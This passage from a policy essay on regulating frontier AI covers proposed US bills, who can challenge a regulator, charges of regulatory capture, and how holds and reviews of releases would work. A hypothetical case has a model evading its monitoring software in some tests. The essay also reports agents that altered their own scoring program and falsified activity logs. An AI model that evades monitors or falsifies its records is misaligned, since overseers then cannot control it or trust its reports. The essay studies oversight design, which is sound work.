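| Rosenbacke and colleagues | A supervisor halts one of three listed actions | What counts as a completed review |
| Amodei's plan | The government blocks training, internal use or release | How long a company waits before using a new model to improve others |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government blocks a dangerous model | Least of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards |
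| MONITOR Act | A company cannot release an advanced model without approval | Potentially a great deal, if officials can attach conditions to approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The Commerce Secretary blocks a release or orders an emergency halt | Safety standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and levels of human oversight |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to a pure power to block. Its original version would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version is better for challengers in this respect because it would leave California's and New York's stronger duties in place.

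The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in determining what developers choose. An agency could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Whether the agency would be directing a company depends on how it uses this power. Each developer could choose how to stay below a published limit that applied to all of them, but an agency that set a separate limit for one company and revised it every month would be taking over that company's research plan.

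Officials can also use licences to direct companies. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before each release, so it would have a strong reason to accept whatever officials hinted they wanted. To prevent this, the law would have to list the grounds for refusal and make officials publish any conditions.

### Who could challenge the regulator

If a federal agency blocked a company, the company could normally ask a court to decide whether the agency had acted arbitrarily. This would improve on the present situation, which LawAI, a legal research institute, calls a serious problem because officials can rely on powers that were never designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process.

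People who want the government to block a model would be in a much weaker position. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against states that used drugs it had not approved for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A watchdog would face the same obstacle if the regulator under the FRONTIER Act did nothing about a dangerous model.

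Licensing has an advantage because an approval is a decision that someone can dispute. But the challenger would still have to show an injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a case by doctors who opposed looser federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe the drug, and the Court found that the rules had not injured them. A watchdog that opposed a model's approval might fail for the same reason.

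Congress could avoid much of this problem by letting qualified outsiders petition the regulator itself, because the constitutional rule about injuries limits federal courts, not agencies. The petitioner would have to identify a broken duty and provide some evidence of it, and the regulator would have to give a reasoned answer by a fixed date. This would suit any of the three bills, and outsiders could use it to question approvals as well as refusals.

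### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. One reason for suspicion is that Anthropic can pay for audits, evaluators and months of waiting more easily than a start-up can. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that their plan has the same problem.

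Some people who favour regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Critics thus suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that burden its rivals and of wanting rules that are too light for itself, and a single law could do both.

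In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) replied to such suspicions by saying that Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led to accusations of capture. In his November essay, he added that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's motives, so these replies are unlikely to persuade anyone who distrusts it.

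Support from groups that distrust the companies is better evidence. A letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and called for compulsory independent audits. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen were among the signatories. Lifland, who wants much tougher limits than Amodei does, also supports a power to block releases. Government control over releases therefore serves more than Anthropic's interests, though the details of a law could still favour the company.

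Those details matter more than who first proposed the law. Rosenbacke and colleagues would scale the rules to a developer's capabilities, keep laboratories from writing them, and cap each contributor's share of the independent body's funding at 20 per cent. Who can appeal also matters, because if only developers can challenge the regulator, every appeal pushes it towards leniency and it will hear mostly from the industry. Letting outsiders challenge approvals would reduce this imbalance but not remove it, because large companies can afford more lawyers.

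### A skipped test

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that before each release it will test whether the finished model can evade the software that monitors it. The company prepares a release and publishes a finding that the risk of losing control of the model is low. An evaluator who works inside the company discovers from the test records that nobody ran the test on the finished model and that the finding relied on a result from an older one.

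The law in this example lets embedded evaluators and registered watchdogs challenge a release if the developer has broken a published safety commitment or misreported its evidence. It also forbids a release without a valid safety finding. The evaluator takes the records to a reviewer, who holds the release for 14 days.

The company has three days to reply. It admits that it skipped the test but says the two models are nearly identical. On day seven, the reviewer decides that the company has no good evidence for this, sets aside the safety finding and sends it back to the company to reconsider. The company then runs the test, and the model evades the monitor in 2 of 200 attempts. It adds a second monitor, repeats the test, finds no evasions, writes a new finding and releases the model on day 15.

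The reviewer has left the choice to the company, which could have restricted access, retrained the model or cancelled the release. It could even have kept one monitor and explained why it considered an evasion rate of 1 per cent acceptable. The reviewer could then have asked only whether the explanation fitted the evidence and the company's own framework. Either side could appeal to a court if it thought the reviewer had misread the promise or gone beyond the law.

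Suppose the reviewer also tells the company to run the test at least 200 times. If the framework describes the test that way, the reviewer is only enforcing a promise. If the reviewer then adds a pass mark of one evasion in 200 attempts, this is still enforcement as long as the figure comes from the framework or the law. But if the reviewer invented the figure, the reviewer has written part of the company's safety policy, although the company can still choose how to reach the target.

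If the hold had no 14-day limit and lasted until the reviewer was satisfied, the company would need the reviewer's permission to release anything, and the reviewer could use that power to obtain concessions unrelated to the skipped test. Suppose the model passes the test, and the reviewer then objects to some of its training data, which the reviewer had known about since the first day. The company will probably stop defending its choices and ask what the reviewer wants. If the reviewer replies that the company must retrain the model without the data and sell it only to hospitals, the reviewer is plainly directing the company. But that direction began with the unlimited hold, which gave the reviewer the means to make these demands.

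Even after the hold reaches its original 14-day limit, the company cannot release the model without a valid finding. It can produce one as soon as it runs the test, so it controls how long the delay lasts after the ruling.

The company might also try to avoid the challenge by deleting the promise from its framework, which California's law allows if the company publishes its reasons. The reviewer should therefore apply the framework that was in force when the company made its finding. This would protect the current challenge, but the company could still drop the test before its next release. Because the reviewer only enforces the company's own promises, preventing this would require a minimum set of tests that the company cannot rewrite, and some public body would have to choose them.

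### Harm that cannot be undone

A successful challenge comes too late if the model has already caused a disaster or thousands of people have copied it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. This is a strong reason to delay a release until the reviewer decides.

A hold also has costs. Suppose it costs $60 million and has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $100 billion. On average it prevents $100 million of harm, so it is worth imposing. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average falls to $10 million and the hold is not worth imposing. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well in the first days of a dispute. The law should therefore specify in advance which missing tests lead to an automatic hold, and leave other cases to the reviewer.

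Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example if the model would have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals exploited it. The company could propose giving the hospital's security team access to the model during the hold. The reviewer should be able to approve this proposal but not draw up the list of permitted users, because that would mean choosing the company's customers.

Holding a release also does nothing about a model the company already uses internally. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were still in training and evaluation. A reviewer would need power over internal use too, as in Amodei's plan. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before companies used them internally.

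### Secret evidence

Outsiders are likely to have less published evidence than they once did. Wang cites a Stanford index that scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Some of the missing information could help an attacker, so a reviewer cannot publish everything.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company may keep the contents of a decision record secret, but never its existence. The company would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld from the public summary. A watchdog would then at least know that a test report existed and could ask the reviewer to read it.

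In cases that involve secret intelligence, British courts can also use a "special advocate", a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who cannot see it. A watchdog could have a similar representative with technical training. However, special advocates generally cannot discuss the secret material with the person they represent. That would hardly matter in a dispute over whether a test took place, but it would matter more if only the watchdog's own researchers were likely to notice that the test was badly designed.

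The records may also be wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. An evaluator who relied on such logs could conclude that a test had gone well. The company should therefore keep the records in a system that the model under test cannot change.

### Challenges by rivals

A competitor could use a challenge to delay a rival's release by two weeks, perhaps while it finished its own model. It could also pay a friendly group to complain on its behalf. This threat would be serious if anyone could put a release on hold just by filing a form.

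American government contracting is a useful comparison because most challengers are rival companies. A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, an agency of Congress. A prompt protest usually stops work on the contract automatically, and the office has 100 days to decide. In recent years about half of protesters have obtained some relief, often because the contracting agency corrected its decision before the office ruled. A self-interested rival can therefore be a good source of information about real mistakes. But 100 days is too long for most model releases, and an agency can let urgent work continue during a protest.

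The reviewer of a model release could rule within two days on whether a complaint contains enough evidence to justify delaying the release. Challengers would have to disclose their funders, and rivals would not see the developer's secrets. The reviewer could make anyone who knowingly filed a false complaint pay for the delay. The rules should not bar all complaints from competitors, because a rival's motive has no bearing on whether the developer ran a given test.

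### Reviews that take too long

In November 2026 METR reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues for *t* months, the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6)

Models' time horizons would grow by about 9 per cent during a 14-day hold and by about 80 per cent during a 90-day review. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for time horizons to double five times and become 32 times as long. A court that took 4.2 years, the average for an environmental appeal, would be reviewing a model whose time horizon was 14 doublings behind those of the newest models.

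These figures measure capability, not danger, and the trend could change. The model under review also does not change during the challenge. But the developer may finish a successor during a long review, and its competitors will keep developing their own models. A 90-day hold on one company could leave it well behind without making the world much safer, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want several laboratories to accept the stops together. A law that covered all of them would secure this more reliably, at least within one country.

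AI could speed up the review by searching test records for gaps. It should not be the only check, because a model from the same developer might share the faults of the model under review. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare one model checking another to a case with a single witness.

Reviewers can also save time by making rulings that apply to later models. In the example, the reviewer decided that a company may not rely on an older model's test result without evidence that the newer model behaves the same way. Even after the developer replaced the model, the next evaluator who found the same shortcut could cite that ruling on the first day.
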